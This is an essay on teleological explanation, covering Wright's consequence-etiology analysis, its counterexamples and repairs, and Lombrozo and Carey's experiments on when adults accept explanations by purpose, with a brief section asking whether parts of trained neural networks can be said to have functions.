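# When explanations by purpose are warranted: consequence etiology, selected functions and trained neural networks

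## What is a teleological explanation, and what is the difficulty with it?

A teleological explanation cites a function, purpose or goal to explain why something exists, has a feature or behaves as it does. A teapot has a handle so that people can lift it without burning their fingers. Vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood. A woman crosses the road to get to the other side. These explanations of an artifact, an organ and an action all answer the question "why?" with an effect that the thing has or should have.

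"Teleological" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Aristotle counted the purpose for which a thing exists or happens, its "final cause", as one of four kinds of cause. According to Lombrozo and Carey's *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006), he thought that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place and that plants have leaves in order to shade their fruit. Most Western adults would now find the claim about rocks absurd, though they still explain tools by their uses and people's conduct by their goals. Biologists also still explain things by purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives examples that run from William Harvey on the heart in 1616 to a 2011 paper on whether the early feathers of dinosaurs served for display or for warmth.

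Each of the three opening facts also has a mechanistic explanation, which describes how it came about without mentioning a purpose. The teapot has a handle because a potter rolled out a strip of clay and pressed its ends against the pot. The vertebrate has a heart because cells in the embryo formed a tube that folded and divided into chambers. The woman reached the far kerb because her leg muscles contracted in a certain order. These explanations are compatible with the explanations by purpose, and a curious person may want both. The rolling and pressing would explain a useless loop on the base of the pot equally well. To explain why the loop is on the side, where a hand can reach it, we have to mention lifting.

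### The time-order problem

Causes come before their effects. A heart can pump only once it exists, so its pumping cannot have helped to bring it into existence. Cheng (2016), in *A Plea for the Plurality of Function*, calls this the puzzle of "time-reversed causality": pumping blood is a property of hearts, and a property cannot exist before the thing that has it. The puzzle is, if anything, sharper for the woman crossing the road. Her arrival on the far side is still in the future when she steps off the kerb, and if a car hits her halfway, she never arrives. It is still true that she was crossing to get there, but it is hard to see how an arrival that never happens can explain her crossing.

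The biologist Ernst Mayr listed this apparent backwards causation as one of four reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his other three were that such talk seems to require a special life force, seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none.

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave a good answer for actions. On their strict account, to explain an event is to deduce its description from true general laws and conditions that held before the event or at the same time. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury briefly drops before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone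 who had known the laws and the conditions in advance could have predicted the drop and the rise. In an explanation of this kind, a future event cannot be one of the conditions.

Explaining an action by its purpose does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that a person acting for a goal is moved by a desire to reach it and a belief that a certain course of action will probably achieve it. When someone crosses a road, "to get to the other side" is shorthand for this desire and belief. She has both before she sets out, so the goal can explain the crossing even if she never arrives. They also warned that anyone can make up a motive after the fact, so an explanation by motives is sound only if observers can test whether the person had the motive and if general laws connect such motives with such acts. A teapot's handle can be explained in the same way,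 because the potter wanted a pot that people could lift and believed that a handle would make this possible.

It does not work for the heart. No embryo wants its blood to circulate, and no one else had a plan for the heart either, unless we bring in a creator. Hempel and Oppenheim considered two things that a biologist might mean by the purpose of an organ. If the biologist means a purpose built into the design of the universe, no observation could test the claim, and it fails as science. If the biologist means only that the organ does something the animal needs in order to live, the claim is testable and often true, but it no longer explains why the organ is there. Their cases were the colouring of a butterfly, which hides it from birds, and red blood cells, which take up oxygen. From the fact that a colouring has the effect of hiding butterflies, one cannot deduce that this species has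 the colouring. (A lock would keep burglars out of a house. It does not follow that the house has a lock.)

Hempel later returned to the problem, and the philosopher Robert Cummins describes his proposal in *Functional analysis*. On this proposal, the heartbeat has the effect of circulating the blood, which supplies nutrients and removes waste, and the organism would not work properly without this. This distinguishes circulation from heart sounds, which the heartbeat also produces but the body does not need. However, such statements still seemed to have no explanatory force.

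Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, tried to supply the missing deduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he argued that every vertebrate with the right bodily organisation, in the right surroundings, circulates its blood; without a heart it would not; therefore it must have a heart. Critics replied that the second premise is false, because an artificial heart can pump blood too. Nagel answered that he was concerned with actual living systems, not every logical possibility, but patients with artificial hearts are actual living systems.

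Even if we grant him the premise, the argument shows only that there is a heart, not what brought it about. A doctor who feels a pulse may conclude that the patient has a heart, but the pulse is not why the heart is there. In the walker's case, an earlier desire connects the crossing with its effect, but we have not yet found anything earlier that connects the heart's presence with its effect. The philosopher Larry Wright looked for this connection in a thing's causal history, which can depend on its effects even when nobody intends them.

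A solution also has to distinguish between a thing's effects, because a useful effect does not always explain why the thing exists. Noses smell odours and hold up spectacles, but adults treat only the smelling as the reason why noses exist, as the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen (1999) points out in a review. Similarly, caves give shelter to bats, but adults do not think that caves are *for* bats. They take the shelter to be a consequence of the forces that hollowed out the rock.

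### Accepted and warranted

Hempel and Oppenheim suggested that people go on explaining nature by purposes because we know purposes from our own conduct, so explanations in those terms feel like understanding. The feeling can be just as strong when the explanation is worthless, so whether people accept a teleological explanation is a separate question from whether it is warranted. People accept an explanation when they judge it good, and psychologists can find out which ones they accept by asking them. An explanation is warranted when the facts it relies on hold, and establishing that requires examining the thing being explained and how it came about.

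"Rain exists so that plants can grow" clearly fails on the second count, and Lombrozo and Carey use it as their example of an unwarranted explanation. Plants do need rain, but their growth doesn't help explain why rain exists. Water vapour cools, condenses and falls over the open sea as well as over fields, and rain fell on the Earth long before there were any plants.

People nevertheless accept such explanations under some conditions. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *Human function compunction*, asked adults to judge explanations with or without time pressure. Those under time pressure accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because the hurried participants made no more mistakes than the others on false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes.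 Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested physical scientists, whose profession rejects explanations of nature by purpose. Boston University's *Even scientists look for purpose in nature, BU psychologist concludes* reports that the scientists also showed a tendency to find purpose in nature when under time pressure. It would therefore be rash to treat an explanation's sounding right as evidence that it is right. A correct explanation can also sound wrong to someone who does not know the history that makes it correct.

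According to three researchers, whether people accept an explanation depends largely on the kind of thing being explained. The anthropologist Scott Atran holds that humans have an innate mental module for living things, which leads them to see the parts of organisms as serving a function, and that culture can extend this way of thinking to artifacts. The psychologist Frank Keil regards thinking in terms of purpose as a mode of understanding in its own right, which children come to favour for biology very early. Kelemen holds that this thinking grows out of our understanding of intentional action, and that young children apply it to almost everything and narrow it only with age and education.

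Keil and Kelemen disagree about when children prefer explanations by purpose, and part of the dispute is about wording. Keil showed children either a plant or an emerald and offered two reasons why it was green: being green was better for it and helped there to be more of its kind, or tiny parts inside it mixed to give the colour. Second graders preferred the purpose for the plant and the tiny parts for the emerald. Kelemen objected, as Lombrozo and Carey relate, that phrases like "better for" and "helps there be more" suit only living things, so the children may have followed the phrasing. The studies in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) used plainer sentences. They asked, for example, whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up over a long time or so that animals would not sit on it and smash it. Seven- and eight-year-olds preferred the purpose, even after hearing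 a purely physical account of how things like clouds form. Ten-year-olds and adults chose purposes only for features of living things, such as the long neck of a prehistoric reptile.

The three largely agree that Western adults accept explanations by purpose for artifacts and the parts of organisms, but not for rocks or mountains. This is a fair description of the adults' judgments but a weaker account of what those judgments are based on, as Lombrozo and Carey show with a teapot. The handle has a purpose and an accidental scratch on the spout does not, though both belong to the same artifact. Even if the owner used the scratch to tell her pot from her neighbour's, that would not be why it was there. The same contrast exists in organisms, because natural selection spreads some traits for what they do, while genetic drift, which is chance variation in which individuals reproduce, spreads others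 regardless.

So a thing's kind does not always indicate its causal history. In ordinary life it usually does, because people make most features of artifacts on purpose. Because kind and history usually go together, earlier experiments could not separate their effects: the experimenters told participants what kind of thing they were judging but not how it had come to be as it was. Lombrozo and Carey therefore varied kind and history separately.

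### A thing that nobody wrote

This clue doesn't help with a trained neural network. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplying and adding. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and large networks have billions of them. Engineers decide how to arrange the calculations, but they usually start the weights at random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, they feed in an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and compute a single number from the output. This number is either a loss, which is high when the answer is wrong, or a reward, which is high when the answer is good. A training algorithm estimates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve that number, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The engineers repeat this with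 other examples, often many thousands or millions of times, until the network gives good answers, ideally even for photographs that weren't used in training.

The engineers chose the examples, the score and the layout, but repeated small changes produced the weights, and nobody wrote the resulting behaviour. Suppose one part of the finished network responds to pointed ears. The engineers wanted correct labels and may never have thought about ears, so Hempel and Oppenheim's answer, which works for the potter and the handle, does not obviously apply to this part. But the part also differs from the rain, since the weights have their present values because of how earlier outputs scored. If responding to ears had not improved the score, the part might well not be there.

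That makes training look something like natural selection, or like operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat behavior that was rewarded. Lombrozo and Carey say that both processes meet Wright's conditions for a sound explanation by purpose, although neither involves intention. It is harder to say whether training does too. Even if it does, a particular part of a network might be like the scratch on the teapot, left over from the random starting weights or carried along by changes that improved the score for some other reason. Saying that the part is *for* detecting ears implies that it is there because detecting ears improved the score.

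## What is a consequence etiology?

Larry Wright set out his solution in a 1973 article, "Functions", and extended it in a 1976 book, *Teleological Explanations*. An etiology is a causal history, as when doctors speak of the etiology of a disease. The philosopher of biology Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, gives Wright's analysis in two clauses. The function of X is Z when:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
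2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Clause 2, the "consequence" clause, is usually easy to satisfy, since hearts pump blood and handles keep fingers off hot clay. It excludes cases like a stone at the bottom of a pond. The stone is there because it sinks, so clause 1 is true. But the stone sank before it lay on the bottom, so sinking is not a consequence of its being there and is not its function.

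The "because" in clause 1 is usually read as the ordinary causal one, as in "the pipe burst because the water froze". A particular heart's own pumping cannot have put it there, but the pumping of earlier hearts helped to do so. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring that inherited the genes for building such hearts, and this continued down to the embryo in which this heart formed. So X in Wright's formula has to stand for a kind of thing and not only for one specimen. Garson describes two ways an effect can help explain a thing's presence. The thing may last because it had the effect earlier, or earlier things of its kind may have had the effect and so produced more of the kind. Wright called such histories "consequence-etiologies" because one of the thing's consequences is part of its etiology.

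Reading X as a kind also accounts for individual failures. A kidney badly damaged by glomerulonephritis, a swelling of its filters, may stop filtering blood. It is still supposed to filter, because kidneys generally do so and that is why they exist. Similarly, crossing a road normally leads to reaching the other side, even though the woman hit by a car halfway across did not get there.

The phrase "is there" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a thing came into existence, that it has lasted, or just that it is in a certain place. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, discusses a rock that someone picks up to hammer in a stake. The rock has a function while she hammers, but it existed long before, and hammering may even shorten its existence. Its usefulness explains why it is in her hand and not on the ground. Nahas worries that this last reading stretches the notion of existence too far,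 and it certainly lets more things satisfy the "because" clause.

### Running the clauses over some cases

The heart's pumping satisfies both clauses. Its thud satisfies only the "consequence" clause, since hearts make the sound but no line of animals came to have hearts because of it. Holding up spectacles also satisfies only that clause, since noses do it but existed for millions of years before spectacles.

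The teapot's handle has a function on Wright's analysis, since lifting is a consequence of having a handle and the potter put the handle there for that reason. The scratch on the spout fails the "because" clause, since an accidental knock put it there. But if a restorer offers to polish the scratch out and the owner refuses because she needs it to recognise the pot, the scratch remains because it identifies the pot. It then has a function on Wright's analysis, although it began as an accident.

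We can check the "consequence" clause by examining the pot as it is now, but to check the "because" clause we have to know about the knock, the restorer and the owner's refusal.

### Three processes that satisfy the analysis

Lombrozo and Carey describe a consequence etiology as "a causal process sensitive to the consequences of changes it produces". Intention, natural selection and operant conditioning all fit this description.

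With intention, the sensitivity lies in someone's beliefs, such as the potter's belief about what a handle would do. This is a design etiology. It doesn't require any earlier handles, since the maker of the first one could have worked out what it would do, but the belief must be true. An owner's belief that a horseshoe brings luck can explain why she nailed it over her door even if it brings none. But in that case bringing luck is not a consequence of the horseshoe's being there, so it is not the horseshoe's function on Wright's analysis.

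Natural selection can make a trait exist because of its consequences without involving any beliefs. Eyes let animals see, and they spread and persisted because animals that could see left more offspring. Biologists had connected purpose with selection well before Wright. Garson quotes the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906 thought the purpose of a reflex was as legitimate a subject as the purpose of an insect's colouring. He also quotes the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who explained in 1963 that cats have sharp, curved claws "to catch mice with". Lorenz meant only that catching mice had survival value, so selection produced cats with such claws. Garson thinks the biologist Francisco Ayala may have been the first to argue explicitly, in 1968, that selection justifies this way of speaking because an effect of the trait helps explain why the trait exists, which is what a teleological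 explanation requires.

In operant conditioning, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever starts pressing it more often. Its later presses occur because earlier presses produced food. This can happen without any rats dying or reproducing, and without the rat having a plan.

Wright brought all of these under one formula. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's 1973 article with having "decisively re-oriented" the debate, and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of its idea. Most of these refinements are attempts to deal with things that satisfy both clauses but seem to have no function.

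### A leak, a heavy man and a stick

The best-known example comes from Christopher Boorse's reply to Wright, *Wright on functions* (1976). As Garson retells it, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the hose, so the leak stays open. By Wright's analysis, knocking out scientists is the leak's function, because it is a consequence of the leak and the reason the leak is still there. But the leak is a defect, and it seems absurd to say it has a function. A single thing can therefore satisfy the formula merely by preventing its own removal, without having been made for anything or descended from anything.

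Restricting natural functions to living things would exclude the leak, but not Boorse's other case. A man's obesity keeps him from exercising, which in turn keeps him obese. His present obesity is therefore there partly because of an effect it had earlier, yet it would be bizarre to say that the function of obesity is to prevent exercise.

Mark Bedau gives the example, which Garson also reports, of a stick that floats down a stream and brushes against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that pins it there. It stays against the rock because it creates the backwash, and it creates the backwash because it is against the rock. The example shows that physical feedback alone is enough to satisfy Wright's clauses, even with no people or organisms involved.

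Garson gives a counterexample to one of the results above. Suppose a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and treats the fault in time. The patient is alive, and the heart still exists, partly because the heart made that sound. Wright would therefore have to grant that making sounds has become a function of this particular heart.

These cases are consistent with the idea that a thing's effects can help to explain its presence. If a visitor asks why nobody has mended the hose, "because it knocks out everyone who tries" is a correct answer, but it would be wrong to add that the leak is there *in order to* knock people out. Wright's solution to the time-order problem therefore still works, though the clauses are too weak as a definition of function.

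### Requiring selection among alternatives

Many philosophers responded by requiring that selection favoured X over something else because X did Z, not just that X persisted because it did Z. Nothing selected the leak over other leaks because it knocked out scientists, or the man's obesity over leanness because it kept him from exercising, and natural selection did not favour hearts for alerting doctors. These theories identify a trait's function with its selected effect, and Garson judges that some version of them is probably the most widely held view among philosophers. Wright thought that selection was enough to give a thing a function, but he did not include it in his definition. Boorse considered the requirement and rejected it.

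It makes the analysis less general. A new gadget has its function as soon as someone builds it, before it has competed with anything, because the designer's intention is sufficient. William Wimsatt, who published a similar account of functions in 1972, suggested that designers carry out a kind of selection by mental trial and error, imagining several versions and building the best. But he also noticed that an omniscient being could act on purpose without having to consider alternatives. Other philosophers reply that a theory of biological function need not cover artifacts. This is defensible, but it means that "for" has different meanings in "handles are for lifting" and "hearts are for pumping."

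William Harvey announced in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. If a function is a selected effect, Harvey seems to have meant something quite different by the word from what a modern biologist means. Wright himself pressed this objection in his 1976 book. The philosopher Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, replies that she is proposing a theoretical definition, like "water is H2O", rather than analysing what people have in mind when they speak of functions. People could identify water long before they knew any chemistry. This reply answers the point about Harvey well, but it is less helpful with present-day biologists, many of whom use "function" for what a trait contributes now and treat its evolution as a separate question.

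Traits that have outlived their usefulness also pose a problem for the selection requirement. One species of cave fish has a rudimentary cyst where its ancestors had an eye. The cyst is there partly because selection once favoured the eye for seeing, but it is not *for* seeing. Defenders of the requirement usually respond by counting only recent selection.

More worryingly, the requirement may not exclude lifeless things. When waves on a beach grind rocks against one another, the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain, because hardness makes rocks last. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock, 2023) follows the dispute over this case. Garson has argued that selection can only act on populations, and that rocks on a beach interact too little to form one. Pierrick Bourrat answers with Darwin's example of two plants at the edge of a desert, which need not interact for a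 drought to select between them. Babcock concludes that some lifeless things do have functions, and that functions come in degrees. That view is consistent, but it gives up much of what the repair was meant to achieve, because anyone who grants functions to the rocks has little reason to refuse them to sticks that a stream has sorted by shape.

A more modest repair requires reproduction but not competition. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong theory, which requires selection, from a weak one, which requires only that the trait's effect helped its bearers survive and reproduce, and so helped the trait itself to be inherited. Garson illustrates the difference with an example from Gabriel Dover. A gene variant that gives no advantage spreads by chance to every member of a small population. Then the environment changes so that no member could survive without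 it. Selection has no alternatives to act on, because every member has the variant, but the variant persists because of what it does. It therefore has a function on the weak theory but not on the strong one.

The weak theory excludes the leak, the stick and the beach rocks because none of them have offspring. But it may readmit the heart sounds, because if the patient whom the doctor saved later has children, the sounds have contributed to the existence of more hearts.

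### Requiring a benefit

A different repair requires Z to be good for someone or something, such as the organism that has X or the person who uses it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. He explains the difference by value, since grubs are good for the woodpecker but coming to rest is neither good nor bad for the pendulum. The requirement excludes Boorse's cases, because the leak benefits nobody and staying inactive is bad for the man. It also excludes the stick, and it handles the beach case better than selection does, because nothing is good for a rock. Bedau had already argued in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991) that natural selection without value is not sufficient for a function.

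But a benefit can be a coincidence. Suppose the scientists in Boorse's laboratory were about to mix an explosive, and passing out saved their lives. The leak does some good, and it persists because it knocks them out, but knocking them out is still not its purpose. To exclude this case, we would have to require that the leak persists *because* its effect is good, and it is hard to say what the goodness adds causally. Eyes spread because animals that could see had more offspring, and that would be true even if we had no opinion on whether having offspring is good.

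We also have to specify who benefits. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so if stinging is the function of the sting, the benefit must go to the colony. And we need to define what is good for an organism without referring to its parts performing their functions, or the definition of function will be circular. This may be possible, but a biologist who states the function of the kidney would still be making a value judgment, which some philosophers accept and many biologists would not.

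### Is the "because" always causal?

Both repairs take it for granted that Wright's "because" refers to a cause. Nahas argues that his writings are ambiguous and support two readings.

On the causal reading, a consequence explains a thing only because it was also one of the thing's causes. This can happen through descent, as with hearts, or in a circle, as when an activity keeps alive the organism that performs it. On the non-causal reading, behaviour occurs because its goal requires it, and we cannot reduce this kind of explanation to causes. Nahas's evidence comes from Wright's 1968 and 1972 papers, where Wright denied that teleological expressions are "translatable into" causal ones and claimed that we can sometimes simply see that behaviour is goal-directed. Nahas thinks the non-causal reading brings Wright close to Aristotle's final causes.

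The non-causal reading suits actions better than some causal accounts do. One such account treats actions as self-maintaining habits, so the goal of an action is to be able to perform it again. Nahas objects that a customer who waves at a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not another chance to wave. This is right, but it does not count against causal accounts in general, because the customer's desire for attention is a cause of the waving. The passages Nahas relies on also predate the two-clause analysis of 1973 and concern behaviour, not organs. Lombrozo and Carey take the 1976 book to argue that teleological explanations are causal. The causal reading also has a practical advantage, because with it we can identify which facts would make an explanation false. If no earlier heart had contributed to survival by pumping, the usual explanation of hearts would be wrong. It is less clear what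 would refute the claim that a goal explains something without causing it.

Nahas also describes explanations that cite an outcome but seem to be neither causal nor teleological. In many species, about half the offspring are male. The statistician R. A. Fisher explained that whenever one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of that sex have an advantage, so the ratio moves back towards one to one. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this an equilibrium explanation. It shows where the population would end up from almost any starting point, but not which route it took, and it doesn't require the population to be aiming at equal numbers.

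### The same sentence with different histories

The causal reading matters for teaching. In *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, Kostas Kampourakis argues that when students say "birds have wings in order to fly", the problem is the history they have in mind, not the sentence itself. Biology teachers often regard the sentence as a misconception.

Kampourakis splits the reasoning into two steps. First, a student observes that organisms have a structure that performs some function, and infers that the structure exists in order to perform it. This step is the same whether or not the student understands evolution. Second, the student supplies a consequence etiology. One student may think that a designer made wings for flying, another that birds have wings because they need them to survive, and a third that selection favoured wings because flying gave animals that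 had them an advantage. Kampourakis counts only the third explanation as legitimate.

The designer's history is correct for a teapot but fails for wings, because nobody designed them. The appeal to need is easier to mistake for the correct answer because it also mentions survival. But needing something does not produce it, and many species have died out because they lacked something they needed. On the selection account, wings spread because of what earlier wings did for the animals that had them, not because later birds needed them. If a student says only "in order to fly", a teacher would have to ask how birds came to have wings to find out which of these explanations the student believes.

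## Do people require that the function helped to cause the feature?

Lombrozo and Carey ran five experiments, mostly with Harvard students, to find out whether Wright's analysis describes the explanations people accept as well as the ones that are warranted. They supplied the history of a feature and tested whether people's judgments changed with it.

The idea that the function must have helped to cause the feature was tested against two rivals. One is that whether people accept an explanation by purpose depends on the kind of thing being explained, and the other is that people require a design etiology. Some of Kelemen's work suggested that design matters. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* reports that Kelemen and Cara DiYanni found children were more likely to accept that the first thunderstorm occurred to give the earth water if they also thought that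 "someone or something" had created it. But a creator who wants the earth watered also provides a consequence etiology, so the children's answers don't show which of the two they needed.

To separate the ideas, Lombrozo and Carey needed cases in which an effect brings about a feature without anyone intending the effect. Such cases are rare in everyday life outside biology, and the ones they wrote are a little contrived.

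### Sally's caves

One of their stories begins, "Sally owns a canyon park that attracts tourists who come to have picnics". The park has many caves, and the best ones are large enough to echo. The story then continues in one of three ways.

In the design version, Sally knows about the echoes, "so she enlarges all the caves so that they produce louder echoes".

In another version, the tourists prefer the caves that echo, but "Sally does not realize that these are popular because of the echo". She notices only that people like the larger caves, and she enlarges the rest. Lombrozo and Carey call this history a "non-intentional consequence etiology"; "unwitting" is shorter. If large caves didn't echo, the tourists wouldn't have preferred them and Sally wouldn't have enlarged the others. The echoes are therefore part of why her caves are large, though she never enlarged a cave to make it echo.

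In the accident version, Sally "accidentally enlarges" the caves while reinforcing them to make them safer. The tourists love the echoes, but by then the caves are already large.

Participants then read the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" and five possible answers. The teleological answer was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." The others were that Sally wanted them that way, that Sally enlarged them (or accidentally enlarged them), that tourists go sightseeing, and that Sally dislikes sandwiches. The last two were included to identify participants who would accept any answer. Participants marked each answer yes or no, according to whether it was true and addressed the question, and could accept more than one. They also rated how satisfying they found each accepted answer, from 1 to 7.

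Other stories gave the same three histories to an artifact or a body part. For example, Sally makes large satellite dishes, which are more sensitive, or she engineers cats with large ears, which help them hear mice better. Similar sets of stories involved things that glow in the dark and things with sharp points. In Experiment 1, each of 36 undergraduates read three stories, which together covered all three histories and all three kinds of thing.

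| Answer accepted | Design | Unwitting | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has this effect (teleological) | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| Someone wanted it that way | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Someone made it that way | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Hardly anyone accepted the irrelevant answers. Students accepted the teleological answer about equally often, with no significant difference, whether the story concerned an artifact, a body part or a natural object. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the kind of object alone decides whether people accept an explanation by purpose. A hat is clearly an artifact, yet most students would not explain its glow by its usefulness to joggers if the maker had picked up the wrong dye. They were also willing to explain the size of a cave by its echo if Sally had enlarged it for that reason.

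Wright's analysis predicts the drop from 86% to 17%, because the effect helped to produce the feature in the design stories but not in the accidents. It doesn't predict the 50% in the unwitting stories, where the effect also helped to produce the feature but half the students still didn't accept it as an explanation. Those who did accept it found it less satisfying than in the design stories (4.17 against 5.77).

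One difficulty with the finding about kind is that a person made or altered every object in these stories, so a reader might think of Sally's caves as artifacts. Lombrozo and Carey concede this, but reply that being an artifact still wasn't enough to make the explanation acceptable. They are right, but we can't infer from the enlarged caves that people would treat an untouched cave and an eye alike. The experiment also had only 12 judgments for each combination of kind and history, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

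### Did the other half miss the connection?

The unwitting stories are harder to follow than the others. A student who didn't notice that the echoes made a difference would be right, by Wright's standard, to reject the teleological answer. If that explains the 50% figure, it does not count against Wright's account.

To check this, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students two unwitting stories each in Experiment 2. In one, Fred, a genetic engineer, sells gophers that eat weeds. His clients prefer gophers with pointy claws, which damage the roots of weeds as the animals dig. Fred sees only that these gophers sell best, and decides to give all his gophers pointy claws. After judging the answers, the students marked as true or false the statement that Fred probably wouldn't have made that decision if pointy claws didn't damage roots.

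Participants agreed with statements of this sort 81% of the time, but accepted the teleological answer only 53% of the time. Many of them therefore understood that the effect had made a difference but still would not accept it as an explanation. Acceptance did not rise after they had considered such a statement. It was 56% for the first story and 50% for the second, which they read afterwards. Of the 32 participants, 28 gave the same verdict both times, so they don't seem to have been guessing.

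Lombrozo and Carey also found that only three people accepted the teleological answer while denying that the effect had made a difference. They suggest that people may require a causal role even if it isn't enough for them to accept the answer. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld later made the stronger claim that participants "had to endorse" the statement about what would otherwise have happened. The figures don't support that claim. Among those who accepted the teleological answer, 90% agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of those who rejected it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Since most people agreed with the statement, few could have accepted the answer while denying it. The low acceptance of accident stories in Experiment 1 is much better evidence that people require a causal role.

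### Does it take a designer?

Perhaps the students who refused wanted someone to have intended the effect. If so, they should also refuse to explain the products of natural selection by purpose, since natural selection involves no intention.

Thirty-six students from Harvard and other selective universities each read one story in Experiment 3. One of the stories was about the "purple-frocked lemur", a nocturnal primate that catches bugs. In the version with artificial selection, anthropologists fear that the species will die out because it hunts badly in dim light, so they breed the lemurs with the largest eyes. In the version with natural selection, the lemurs with larger eyes have always caught more bugs, lived longer and left more offspring. Both versions end with modern lemurs that have very large eyes.

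The teleological answer was that large eyes are better for catching bugs. Of the students who read about artificial selection, 78% accepted this answer, compared with 94% of those who read about natural selection. With 18 students in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. None of the students who read about natural selection accepted that the lemurs had large eyes because the anthropologists wanted them that way. People therefore don't seem to need a designer to accept a teleological explanation.

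Lombrozo and Carey mention two ways this result might mislead. People may have heard biologists talk about purposes so often that the answer sounded right, or they may secretly think of natural selection as intentional. Nobody accepted "that's the way the purple-frocked lemur wanted them", which is some evidence against the second possibility. But the questionnaire offered no answer about what Nature wanted or what the lemurs needed, and *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* treats an appeal to an organism's needs as a hidden assumption of design. A student who held that view could have given the same answers as one who understood selection.

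Natural selection and deliberate design are both familiar patterns. People often make things for a purpose, and most students have learned that useful traits spread. Sally's unwitting enlargements are less familiar, because hardly anyone already has an idea of a park owner who copies whatever is popular without asking why. Lombrozo and Carey therefore suspected that people want the process to be general, meaning that it conforms to a predictable pattern.

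### Three stories about Fred

Experiment 4 was designed to make an unfamiliar process look like a pattern. Of 72 people from the Harvard summer community, half read a single unwitting story, such as the one about pointy claws. The other half read the same story after two similar ones. In the gopher set, Fred first notices that gophers with a high metabolism sell well, without realising that they sell because they eat more weeds. Then he notices the same about gophers with large noses, which are better at telling weeds from other plants by smell. Each time, he gives all his gophers the feature he noticed.

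Acceptance of the teleological answer rose from 58% after one story to 81% after three. To check whether merely hearing about useful effects three times caused the rise, Lombrozo and Carey gave another 18 people three accident stories in a row, and only three people accepted the teleological answer. Repetition therefore raises acceptance only if the effect helped to cause the feature.

This is their main evidence that generality matters, but it is weaker than it looks. The repeated stories also raised acceptance of the mechanistic answer, that Fred had genetically modified the gophers, from 75% to 97%. Lombrozo and Carey say the repetition highlighted the generality of all the relevant causes. But people don't need three examples to see that modifying an animal's genes can change its claws. Reading three stories may have made the events clearer, or made people more willing to accept any true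 statement about causes. The repeated accidents can't rule this out, because in those stories the effect was not a cause of the feature.

Acceptance of a single unwitting story also varied, from between 50% and 58% in Experiments 1, 2 and 4 to 72% in Experiment 5, where nobody had read any earlier stories. The 81% in Experiment 4 is higher than that 72% by three people out of 36.

It is also unclear what the extra stories taught people. They all concern one man, Fred, and his customers, so people could learn about his habits from them but hardly anything about how common such habits are. In *Teleological Explanation*, an earlier conference summary of the project, Lombrozo and Carey (2003) wrote of "familiarity" where they later wrote of generality, and the older word may describe the experiment better. The summary reports 100% acceptance for artificial selection and 83% for natural selection.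 This is the reverse of the order reported later, which fits the view that the difference between the two is due to chance. The summary also reports a rise from 50% to 91% after similar stories, but it isn't an independent replication, since the 2006 paper grew out of the same work.

Experiment 5 tested the role of generality in another way. If people disagree about unwitting stories because some find the process more typical than others do, those who accept the teleological answer should also find a parallel story more believable. Each of 36 Harvard students judged one unwitting story. In one, Carl sells joggers hats that glow in the dark. He makes them that way because bright hats sell, and doesn't know that his customers want to be visible to drivers. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how plausible it was that something similar would happen. In Carl's case, the parallel story was that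 he finds introductory yoga books sell quickly and orders more, without knowing that joggers are buying them for the stretches.

Those who had accepted the teleological answer gave the new story 6.23 on average, and those who had rejected it gave 5.50. Accepting the other true answers made no such difference, so the result doesn't just reflect a general tendency to agree. But Lombrozo and Carey used a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the result would have just missed the 5% threshold for significance. Only ten people had rejected the teleological answer, and they too found the yoga books fairly plausible. Among the 26 who had accepted it, those who found the explanation more satisfying also tended to find the parallel story more plausible (r = 0.40, significant on a two-tailed test), which is somewhat better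 evidence.

Lombrozo and Carey conclude that adults accept a teleological explanation when two conditions hold:

1. The function played a causal role in bringing about the feature.
2. The process by which it did so seems general.

Deliberate design and natural selection satisfy both conditions, which would explain why the kind of thing being explained seemed so important in earlier research. A rock rarely has its shape because of something that shape does, and when it does, the causal history is likely to be so unusual that people still hesitate to explain the shape by its purpose.

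The evidence for the causal condition is good, at least for educated adults who know the history, but that for the generality condition is only suggestive and could well be overturned by a larger experiment.

### Explanation for Export

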